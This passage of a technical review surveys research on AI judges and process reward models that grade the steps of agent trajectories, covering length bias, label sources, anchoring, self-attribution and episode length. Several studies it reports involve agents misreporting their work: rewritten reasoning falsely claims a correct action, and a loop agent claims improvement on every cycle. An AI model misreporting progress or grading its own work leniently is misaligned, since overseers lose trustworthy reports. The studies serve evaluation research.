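Even so, this may be a poor trade for long trajectories. If a run passes only when every step passes, the increase in false fails would cut the pass rate of clean ten-step runs from 62% to about 26%. The results on ProcessBench are also less favourable. On its OlympiadBench problems, the retrained grader found 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of fully correct solutions, down from 85.5%. The invented "too early" steps might contribute, because a grader trained to reject them could also reject legitimate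 shortcuts.

### Longer steps score higher

A PRM's score can also depend on the length of a step. To separate length from quality, *CoLD* lengthened the steps of existing solutions, either by repeating the text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it more wordily. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The same PRM scored both versions and consistently gave the longer ones higher scores.

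Their correction computes a new score

r* = r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · ℓ

from the PRM's score r and the number of tokens ℓ in the step. The term α · ℓ is a plain penalty on length. The number b comes from a second, much smaller model, the bias estimator, whose task is to pick up wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. The researchers set the constants c and α by hand.

If the estimator learned to recognise good reasoning, the correction would subtract quality along with length. To prevent this, the researchers scramble the estimator's input by adding a small random shift to the number that represents each token. When they train both models together, the loss penalises any correlation between the PRM's score and step length and rewards a correlation between b and step length. Without the scrambling, accuracy fell and the PRM selected longer solutions.

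In tests of the method, a PRM chose one of 16 candidate solutions to each problem. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solution fell from 556 to 313 tokens. On GSM-Plus, an easier set, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.8%. The length penalty alone added only 0.3 points to the average accuracy across the two sets.

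The reduction in length is partly due to the test, in which eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight. Choosing an original over its own copy shortens the result but cannot change whether the answer is right. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because it requires the PRM to choose a different solution. That gain was smaller for two weaker solvers, averaging about 1.1 points for each. Adding the correction to an existing model, EurusPRM-Stage1, without retraining it lowered accuracy on one of these solvers' solutions by 0.9 points. The evidence that PRMs favour wordy steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that this correction reliably makes them more accurate.

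### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. A common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish a solution several times from a given step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, the Qwen team sampled eight continuations and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right final answer.

One method labels a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. This label records whether the model can still succeed from that point, which differs from whether the step is right. A capable model may notice a mistake and recover, and a weak one may fail after a good step. If each continuation succeeds with probability v, the step gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − v)^8. If v is 10% both for a blunder on an easy problem and for a sound move on a hard one, the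 method would approve the blunder 57% of the time and reject the sound move 43% of the time. In tests of several stricter thresholds, performance fell as the required number of successful continuations rose.

The team compared label sources by training otherwise similar PRMs on sampled labels, labels from an AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and the human labels in PRM800K. The table shows how often each PRM located the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepted a solution with no errors.

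| Source of labels | School level: first errors found | School level: sound solutions accepted | Olympiad level: first errors found | Olympiad level: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 62% | 91% | 12% | 54% |
| AI judge | 44% | 99% | 22% | 95% |
| People | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |

The PRM trained on sampled labels did well on easy problems. On hard ones it rejected nearly half of the sound solutions and still missed most of the errors, much as the calculation suggests. The PRM trained on the AI judge's labels was lenient at both levels. The judge itself found only 37% of first errors at Olympiad level and accepted 91% of the sound solutions, so the PRM seems to have picked up the judge's leniency and amplified it. The PRM trained on human labels found the most errors at Olympiad level, although it had less than a third as many training solutions as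 the other two.

As a remedy, the team kept a solution only if the sampled labels and the AI judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The Qwen grader that accepted 69% of faulty steps on PRMBench was trained on labels filtered this way. The filter removes solutions on which the two methods disagree, but it keeps faulty steps that both methods label as correct.

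Training on sampled labels also biases a step grader towards grading outcomes. The team collected solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step, and most of the open PRMs they tested detected the fault in fewer than 30% of these solutions. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A grader of this kind would probably mark the refund step as correct when the agent refunds an eligible customer without checking eligibility. Nearly all continuations from the unchecked refund end with the right sum in the right account, so sampling would label the step correct.

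### Grading the steps of agents

An agent can take a reasonable step that achieves nothing, which happens less often in mathematics. For example, a search can come back empty, or a valid web address can return an error. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels: +1 for a correct step that advances the task, 0 for a neutral or exploratory one, and −1 for an incorrect or harmful one. The dataset contains 1,000 trajectories from five agents working on 200 tasks, ranging from web research to simulated customer service. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps and agreed on 89.1% of them.

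Twenty language models then acted as judges, each reading a complete trajectory and labelling every step. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps on which the judge's label matched the human one. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the judge and the human annotators gave the first −1 to the same step, or neither gave a −1.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
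| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Based on the published label breakdown, a judge that labelled every step +1 would have a step accuracy of roughly 63%. Eight of the 20 judges scored lower than that, and all eight are open models. The newest judges in the test date from early 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

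Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of the best closed and the best open judge. Both gave too many +1 labels, especially the open one, Qwen3-30B. Both had the most difficulty with neutral steps, which they sometimes mistook for errors but more often for progress. These steps are hard to label partly because the value of an exploratory step may depend on what the agent later does with the result, while the instructions told the judges to use only what the agent knew at the time. Some judges also made the opposite mistake, failing correct steps by imposing rules that the task didn't contain.

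The human labels may also be biased, because the annotators could see suggestions from three AI models, two of which were also among the judges. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without suggestions, 84% of its labels matched the originals, compared with 89% agreement between the original annotators. The suggestions may have influenced the annotators somewhat, but the final labels agreed with each model on only 67% to 72% of steps.

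*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge, given the history of an agent's run, can choose the correct next action over a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 chose correctly 74.4% of the time. Three PRMs for mathematics scored between 51% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%, so what they had learned about mathematical steps hardly helped.

GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 50% on one group of tasks, taken from a function-calling test called BFCL. In one of these tasks, the wrong action copies files by giving their full paths. This matches what the user wanted, but the tool can copy only within the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A judge that looks mainly at intent would favour the wrong action. But there were only 111 test cases, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had helped to verify the answers, which makes their low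 scores puzzling. Either they approve an answer already marked correct more readily than they find it on their own, or some of the answers are wrong.

Asking a judge to choose the better of two actions cannot measure leniency, because a judge that would pass both if it saw them separately can still choose the better one.

### Errors that spread to later steps

Suppose a refund agent looks up the wrong order at step 2. It then reads the right policy for the item in that order, checks eligibility properly, issues the refund and writes a clear reply. One could count only the lookup as faulty, or all five steps, since the last four rely on the wrong order.

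Fan and colleagues give −1 to an error and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. They wanted to avoid giving credit to work built on a mistake, and to make the annotators more consistent.

This choice of labels affects how biased a judge appears. A judge that grades each step on its own terms would flag only the wrong lookup at step 2. Against labels that spread the error to later steps, it would catch one of the five faulty steps, a specificity of 20%, and look extremely lenient. A judge that spreads errors would flag steps 2 to 6. Against labels that treat each step separately, it would pass only one of the five sound steps, a sensitivity of 20%, and look extremely harsh. Yet both judges apply their own rule perfectly, and both have a first-error accuracy of 100%.

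Some of the lean towards +1 could therefore come from judges that noticed an error but did not carry it forward to later steps. This would still be a mistake, since the instructions stated the rule, but a different one from overlooking the error. First-error accuracy is a better guide to whether judges notice errors because it depends much less on how errors spread. Even the best judge was wrong on this measure in about a third of trajectories.

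Fan and colleagues also tested whether the error-spreading rule makes step labels more useful for picking the best of eight attempts at a web research task. Dropping the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With the non-thinking DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8%. The researchers conclude that the rule helps when a judge can follow a chain of errors reliably. But the percentages fit a test of only 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks.

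Marking every step after an error as wrong until the agent recovers also favors agents that give up early. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks. If two agents both go wrong at step 4, one that stops there has 75% of its steps correct (three of four), while one that continues to step 10 without recovering has 30% (three of ten). Even a perfect judge would report these percentages, so averaging step scores would reward the agent that quit.

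### What flagged steps can and cannot show

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) checked judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. Open-weight judges read the runs of customer-service and data-analysis agents one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and explained each error they flagged. Three experienced data scientists then rated each flag as correct, correctly placed but badly explained, or unwarranted. For the strongest judge, the paper reports about 88% agreement on the location of errors and 65% on the reasoning. Pooling the published counts gives slightly lower figures of 87% and 60% for Qwen3-235B, and 84% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort. With low effort, the figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 59% and 35%.

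Even when a judge flags the right step, its explanation is often wrong, which matters to a developer who wants to fix the agent.

These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are justified. The annotators looked only at flagged steps, because searching the rest for missed errors would have meant grading every run from scratch. Precision says little about how many errors a judge misses. With g as the share of sound steps,

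precision = (1 − g) × specificity / [(1 − g) × specificity + g × (1 − sensitivity)]

If half the steps are faulty, the Qwen PRM from the start of this section has a precision of 87%, although it misses 69% of the faults. If one step in ten is faulty, its precision falls to 42%.

All the judges graded the same runs, so their counts can be compared. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly located 362 errors, while Qwen3-235B had higher precision but correctly located only 216.

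The two studies also define errors differently. Pisupati and colleagues told their judges to flag unnecessary steps, some of which Fan and colleagues would label neutral. The same objection to a redundant lookup could therefore be correct in Pisupati's study and a false fail in Fan's.

The pairings of judges and agents also allow a test of self-preference. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B each judged runs by Qwen3-235B and by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B. Neither judge flagged its own family significantly less often than the other family. This test is weak because the agents were not equally good. Both judges found fewer errors in Qwen's runs, and a real difference in quality could hide a preference or look like one.

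According to human verdicts on the customer-service runs, 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags against Qwen were unjustified with high effort, compared with 11% of its flags against its relative GPT-OSS-20B. This gap could reflect self-preference, but it could also arise if Qwen made fewer real errors. If a judge raises false alarms at a constant rate, a larger share of its flags will be wrong when the agent is better. Qwen's flags were unjustified about equally often for both agents, 11% against itself and 10% against GPT-OSS-20B.

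## When one verdict influences the next

The judges in Pisupati and colleagues' study graded each step separately, but many working systems don't do this. A judge may grade an episode in one long conversation, with its earlier scores still in view. Even if it starts a new conversation for each step, it usually reads the same agent's account of the work every time. If the agent receives the verdicts during the episode, they can also change what it does next. The formula for the effective number of verdicts combines these effects into one correlation, but their causes need different remedies.

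### Earlier scores left in view

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score changes the next one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of deliberately middling quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the mark for acceptance. One prompt gave no history, and another said the text was a revision. A third added an attempt number and a "prior score", which was a random number below 3.99. The texts never changed, so the number gave no information about their quality. The study made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, prompt and one of four randomness settings. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

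The table compares the prompt containing a prior score with the prompt that gave no history.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 points |
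| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 points |

All of the eight judges except Llama 3.1 8B scored the texts lower by more than chance would explain, though for two of them the drop was tiny. The average drop was only 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text, which is mildly reassuring for people who grade coding agents. None of the judges dates from 2026.

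A low prior score sometimes had about the same effect however low it was. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without a history and 4.36 with one, and a prior score of 3.9 lowered the result about as much as a prior score of 1.0. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this response threshold-like, because the presence of a low score seems to matter more than its value. But among the other models, only the smallest Llama showed this pattern, and only partly. On one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's own score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point of prior score.

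The researchers also tried two common remedies on that summary. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the score (chain-of-thought) increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. This was partly because the baseline changed. The judge gave about 3.82 under either prompt when it saw a prior score, but without one, the analysis raised its score from 4.25 to 4.46. When the judge was told to disregard prior scores, its score no longer depended on how low the prior score was, but the drop was still 0.46 points.

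The same study used 441 real messages from a compliance system, which people had labelled as compliant, "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier had misjudged 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors (21.6%) when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 (11.3%) when it saw the old, wrong one, a 48% reduction. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and 17 of those verdicts (10.18%) flipped to the wrong label when it was shown. The warning helped on these messages, as overall accuracy no longer fell and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts flipped. It was unclear whether chain-of-thought helped.

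All of this concerns revision rounds, in which the earlier score belongs to a previous version of the same work, whereas the earlier scores in an agent episode belong to other steps. The finding carries over only if the judge has those scores in its context and its score for the order lookup affects its score for the policy reading, despite the new evidence in that step. For the same effect to cause leniency, high prior scores would also have to pull later scores upwards, and Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low ones.

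In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), the earlier verdicts concern other items, which makes the setup closer to an episode. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 answered questions, nine in ten of which had the same answer. On average, the history changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points. Temkit describes this as a shift towards the prevailing answer, but the published average has the opposite sign to what the paper's formula would give. The effect was about twice as large on items where a model's answers already varied without any history. A run of negative verdicts had about 1.5 times the effect of a run of positive ones, and five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty.

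That last result suggests that the error levels off. Suppose each score takes over a fraction c of the error in the score before it. A judge with a bias of b on isolated steps then drifts to a bias of

b / (1 − c)

and stays there. With b = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the bias settles at 0.10 within a few steps, and the noise in a 50-step mean doubles from 0.028 to 0.056. A threshold-like judge would behave differently. If it wrongly gives the first step a low score, and every later score then drops by 0.08 (GPT-4.1's average shift, converted to a scale from 0 to 1), the sum of 50 scores loses about 4 points because of one mistake. In neither case does the bias per step keep growing, but the earliest verdicts gain influence over the whole episode.

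### The agent's account of its own work

Judging each step in a new conversation removes the earlier scores, but the agent's commentary is still in the record. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote only the agent's written reasoning in 800 recorded web-browsing episodes, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one episode, the user wanted to check in on 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, marked the original record as a failure but passed the version in which the agent claims to have selected 30 March.

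Invented progress of this kind raised the false-pass rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. More confident wording without new claims raised them by 5 to 10 points. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini rose by only about 7.5 points, and a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced that rise to 3 points. The same warning reduced GPT-4o's rise only from 27 points to 18.

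These judges gave one verdict per episode, so the numbers don't directly measure dependence between steps. But if a judge grades every step, a false claim at step 3 is still in the record at steps 4, 5 and 6 and can mislead the judge each time. The judge's errors will then not be independent, even if each verdict comes from a separate call.

An agent can also be too lenient when it grades its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a new conversation, as something the user had submitted, or in the model's own earlier turn. In the new conversation, a random working patch outscored a random broken one 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated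 the patch in a single turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In one test, approval of insecure patches became five times as likely when they appeared as the model's own work.

Unlike self-preference, this bias comes from where the patch appears in the conversation, since the patch itself is identical in both conditions. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, and giving it more room to reason brought no consistent improvement. In the code tests, the bias was weak or absent when another model had written the patch, so a developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on stored examples may well miss it. Khullar and colleagues did not test long episodes, so their data don't show whether the leniency grows as more of the model's own actions accumulate in the conversation.

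Models also tend to stick with their own answers outside coding. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models that could see their first answer became more confident in it and changed it less often after contrary advice, even though seeing it gave them no new evidence that it was right. A judge that passed step 3 might be similarly slow to reconsider that verdict when evidence against it appears at step 10.

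### Verdicts that change what the agent does next

In the cases so far, the judge's verdicts did not affect the episode. But when an agent works in a loop and keeps only the changes a judge accepts, it also builds on any change the judge wrongly accepts.

Park and Choi (2026) built such a loop in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent had six cycles to edit a small web app so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator counted the sign-ups from the finished pages, on a network the agent could not reach. After each cycle, a gate kept the change or restored the previous version, and the agent received the verdict before trying again. Park and Choi compared three gates, running each three times. The first relied on the agent's own claim. The second was a stronger model that read the full files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject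 by default. The third accepted a change only if the simulator had counted more sign-ups.

| Gate | Changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that did harm | Best version, sign-ups | Final version, sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 of 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 9 of 18 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Counted sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The starting version had 33.3 sign-ups on average. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the change had no effect or did harm. One run under the first gate shows how the loss happened. Three changes, which removed needless steps and added a clear button, raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then followed standard advice by adding praise from customers, a sign-up field and a named testimonial. Sign-ups fell to 91, but the loop recorded all three additions as successes.

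The zero in the last row follows from the gate's rule and isn't a finding. The study did find that the stronger judge performed poorly with so much to read. It accepted 40% of the harmful changes (4 of 10) and rejected 38% of the real improvements (3 of 8), though these samples are too small to tell whether it did better than a coin toss. One of its three false fails was also defensible. The agent had removed the email verification step, which raised the count, and the judge objected that this would only inflate unverified sign-ups.

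Park and Choi blame missing information more than poor judgment. They gave the same judge a second task, in which success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, and it accepted no useless changes. The gate that relied on the agent's claims still accepted useless changes half the time. In another test, the agent learned only whether the third gate had accepted a change, with no numbers, and the final version still averaged 110 sign-ups. So the benefit seems to come from keeping the right changes rather than from guiding the agent. The size of the effect depends on how the simulator rewards each feature, and three runs per gate make this a pilot. The result resembles the case that prompted the work, a live service whose agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

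A verdict can also do damage by interrupting an agent that was on course. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict during an episode whether the agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing episodes that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful episodes that they ruin. The success rate then changes by

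p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot with household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and interruptions should have helped slightly. They did, by 2.8 points in the full test with one of the methods. On a question-answering test where agents mostly succeeded, the critic left GLM-4.7's success rate between 67% and 70%, against 70% without it. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% at best.

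The critic predicted failures well, with an overall AUROC of 0.94, and a version 23 times larger did no better. The agents differed mainly in how well they handled interruptions. A false fail can also be hard to detect, because if the needless interruption makes the agent fail, the critic's prediction looks correct in the log. A developer who checks the critic only on episodes where it intervened will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

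### Fresh context and its cost

The simplest way to stop earlier verdicts from influencing later ones is to grade each step in a new conversation. Temkit recommends this, and in Khullar and colleagues' tests it avoided the leniency towards the model's own turns. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured a related gain on school essays. When a judge scored five aspects of an essay in one call, a shared impression affected all five scores, and the unexplained correlation between them had a median of 0.31. Separate calls reduced the median to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six inexpensive judges tested. If step verdicts behaved like this, any number of them would be worth at most about six independent verdicts when graded separately, compared with about three when graded together.

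A call that contains only the current step leaves out context the judge needs, though. A judge given only the refund can't detect that the agent skipped the eligibility check. The developer can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each step and pasting in the record so far without the scores, but this costs more because each call rereads the earlier steps. If each step takes 1,000 tokens, fifty such calls read about 1.3 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for a single pass. Khullar and colleagues point out that asking the agent to rate itself in its existing conversation saves much of this cost, which makes the biased format tempting.

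Even the record so far may not be enough to judge a step, because the step's value can depend on what follows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* using JEV, a decision model of the kind described earlier. In one household task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. When JEV was given only the record up to each action, it scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. When it was given the whole episode, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76. The researchers then used JEV's scores to train a small agent, which completed 82.9% of its tasks when the scores were based on whole episodes and 78.3% when they were based only on the record so far.

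Showing a judge the whole episode can also make its verdicts depend on each other, because it sees the same ending when it scores every step. When JEV was asked whether the task would succeed after a given action, it gave an average of 0.63 to steps that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to steps that changed nothing, so it was in effect grading the outcome each time. When it was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. The whole episode is also available only after it ends, so it can't help a judge that has to stop a bad refund.

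A compromise between the two is to carry forward notes on the evidence without any scores. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), a model first notes the consequences of each step, and a second stage judges the episode from these notes. Accuracy fell when the second stage received the raw screenshots and actions instead. For one model, Qwen2.5VL, the raw record gave worse results than the final screenshot alone. However, a mistake in an early note will distort the final verdict just as a false claim by the agent would.

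Some people would deliberately let the judge see earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge research on human raters in which seeing an earlier score improved calibration when individual ratings were noisy. The earlier scores in their own study were random, so any pull towards them was an error, but real scores are informative because an agent that was careless in four steps is more likely to be careless in the fifth. If the earlier score is an independent estimate of the same quality, combining it with the new one also reduces the noise.

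This argument fits revisions better than steps. The earlier score usually comes from the same judge, which may repeat its mistakes, so the two scores are rarely independent. A judge that used the score as information should also react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9, and GPT-4.1 did so on the summary but not on the creative-writing text. The risk is greatest when an agent that has done well suddenly goes wrong. For example, high scores for a correct lookup and a correct policy reading would raise the verdict on an unchecked refund that followed.

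A scored example from outside the episode avoids that risk. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding such an example to the prompt to keep the judge's scale steady. If the developer uses the same example at every step, the example can't carry one verdict's influence into the next, and any shift it does cause is roughly the same throughout.

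## How trajectory length changes a judge's errors

A longer trajectory gives a judge more to read, whether it rereads the record at every step or grades the whole episode at once. Two known weaknesses could change its errors in different ways as the record grows. Verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers that some judges show on single responses, would make a judge approve long episodes too readily. It would pass more good episodes and more bad ones, so sensitivity would rise with length and specificity would fall. Language models also lose accuracy on long inputs. A judge that misreads long episodes should reject more good ones and pass more bad ones, so both rates would fall.

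### Successful episodes that judges reject

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks came from five existing test sets and ranged from online shopping to office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning in the trajectories and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had risked unwanted side effects and whether it had got stuck in a loop. When a second expert relabelled one agent's runs on one test set, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Most of the AI judges read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step but, unlike the experts, saw only the final state of the web page.

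*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) reports how often three of these judges passed successful episodes of different lengths. AER is an older judge design, which Lù and colleagues also ran on GPT-4o.

| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

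GPT-4o, as the judge, rejected 12% of the successes among the shortest episodes and 64% among the longest. Verbosity bias would make such false fails less common in longer episodes, and leniency produces false passes, so neither explains the rise. Over the whole benchmark, however, the judge looks lenient, since it overestimated the success rate of all four agents by 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points. A developer who saw only those totals would not suspect that it was rejecting most of the successes among the longest episodes.

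Ameur and colleagues took the figures from an earlier analysis of the public data, which they did not rerun, and they do not claim that length caused the drop. The sample may also be small, since the three figures for the longest third would fit 8, 16 and 21 approvals out of 44 successes. Even so, a fall from over 80% to under 50% is too large to be chance.

### Long episodes are also hard episodes

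Agents tend to take more steps on harder tasks, and they fail those tasks more often. This alone could lower a judge's sensitivity, even if the judge reads long episodes just as well as short ones.

Suppose a judge gives each episode a single score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for failures and 2 for successes. The judge passes an episode if success is more likely than not, given the score and how often agents succeed at such tasks. If half of all episodes succeed, the cut-off is 1, and the judge passes 84% of the successes and rejects 84% of the failures. If only 15% succeed, the cut-off rises to about 1.87, and the judge passes 55% of the successes and rejects 97% of the failures, even though its scores separate the two as well as before.

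Something similar seems to happen in AgentRewardBench. Its test sets include WebArena, which has everyday web tasks, and WorkArena++, which has office tasks made up of several smaller ones. The counts below are derived from the rates Lù and colleagues published for the GPT-4o judge.

| Test set | Success rate according to experts | Successes passed | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | 106 of 119 (89%) | 146 of 191 (76%) |
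| WorkArena++ | 15% | 29 of 52 (56%) | 279 of 296 (94%) |

On the harder tasks, the judge passed far fewer of the successes but caught more of the failures. In the model above, the gap between the typical scores of successes and failures is about 1.95 for WebArena and 1.73 for WorkArena++. The judge was therefore nearly as good at telling successes from failures on the harder tasks, and its sensitivity fell mostly because it was stricter.

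Strictness probably can't explain the whole drop in the longest third. If that group contained 44 successes, its success rate was between 10% and 12%, and the model predicts a sensitivity of 46% to 50%. GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity matches that prediction, but GPT-4o's and AER's were well below it. Strictness alone would reduce sensitivity to AER's 18% only if about 2% of the long episodes had succeeded. Since AER and the GPT-4o judge both run on GPT-4o, the difference between them must come from the instructions and evidence each receives.

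Another complication is that the longest group includes "capped" episodes, in which the agent used all its allowed steps. An agent may finish the task without noticing and continue until it reaches the limit. An expert who looks through the screenshots can count that as a success, but a judge that relies on the agent announcing that it has finished will probably mark the episode as a failure.

The type of failure also changes with length, which affects specificity. A short failed episode often ends with a confident wrong answer, whereas in a long one the agent may repeat the same click twenty times. Judges are good at spotting such repetition, and the GPT-4o judge detected about 97% of the episodes the experts had marked as repetitive. High specificity on long episodes could therefore mean only that their failures are easier to see.

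### Comparing two long trajectories

One way to rule out a preference for length is to have the judge choose between two trajectories of about the same length. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Plan-RewardBench, a test set of 1,171 trajectory pairs. Both trajectories in a pair show an agent using software tools to respond to the same request.

About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by various models. The rest contained deliberately introduced errors, such as a dropped constraint, an arithmetic mistake or a failed call that the agent repeats unchanged. A panel of AI judges scored every trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, keeping a pair only if a separate comparison by an AI judge confirmed the order. They also roughly matched the lengths of the two trajectories in each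 pair. In the hardest group of planning tasks, for example, the better trajectories averaged 6,523 tokens and the worse ones 6,554. The exception was a group of 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests, where the worse trajectory was 83% longer on average.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for language models that compared the two trajectories directly, and more gradually for scalar reward models, which score one trajectory at a time.

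Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a direct comparison doubles the input length. A judge comparing two 17,000-token trajectories must read about 34,000 tokens at once, while a scalar model scores each one separately and reads at most 17,000 at a time. The comparing judge must also keep track of which mistake occurred in which of two similar runs.

The results below chance are harder to explain, because each judge saw every pair in both orders, and one that always chose the first trajectory would score exactly 50%. A judge would score reliably lower only if it preferred the worse trajectory, but these results may reflect a small sample. The longest input with a single trajectory, including the request and the tool descriptions, was 29,622 tokens, so inputs above 32,000 tokens must contain two unusually long trajectories. There can't be many such pairs, and with so few, a judge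 that guesses could easily score below 50%.

The results look different when length means the number of turns instead of tokens.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Here the judges were more accurate on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, while the scalar models fell almost to chance. The two kinds of grader therefore rank in opposite order under the two measures of length. One reason may be that a single turn can return three words or a whole web page, so many turns don't always mean a long input. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Most of the shortest trajectories come from tasks where no tool is useful, which average 2.2 turns and are hard to judge for reasons other than length.

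Individual judges also responded very differently to harder and longer tasks. On requests with several user messages, GPT-5 chose correctly 64% of the time in the easier group and 46% in the harder one, where trajectories were nearly twice as long. Qwen-Plus scored 68% and 69%. Unlike Qwen-Plus, GPT-5 no longer scored above chance in the harder group, though with only 73 pairs there, its 46% is not reliably worse than guessing.

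The labels are another reason for caution. Two people checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, though they agreed least on planning tasks. But AI judges labeled most of the remaining pairs, and they had to read the same long trajectories. If they misread the longest ones, a judge being tested would be marked wrong for reading them correctly.

### Whole episodes in one request

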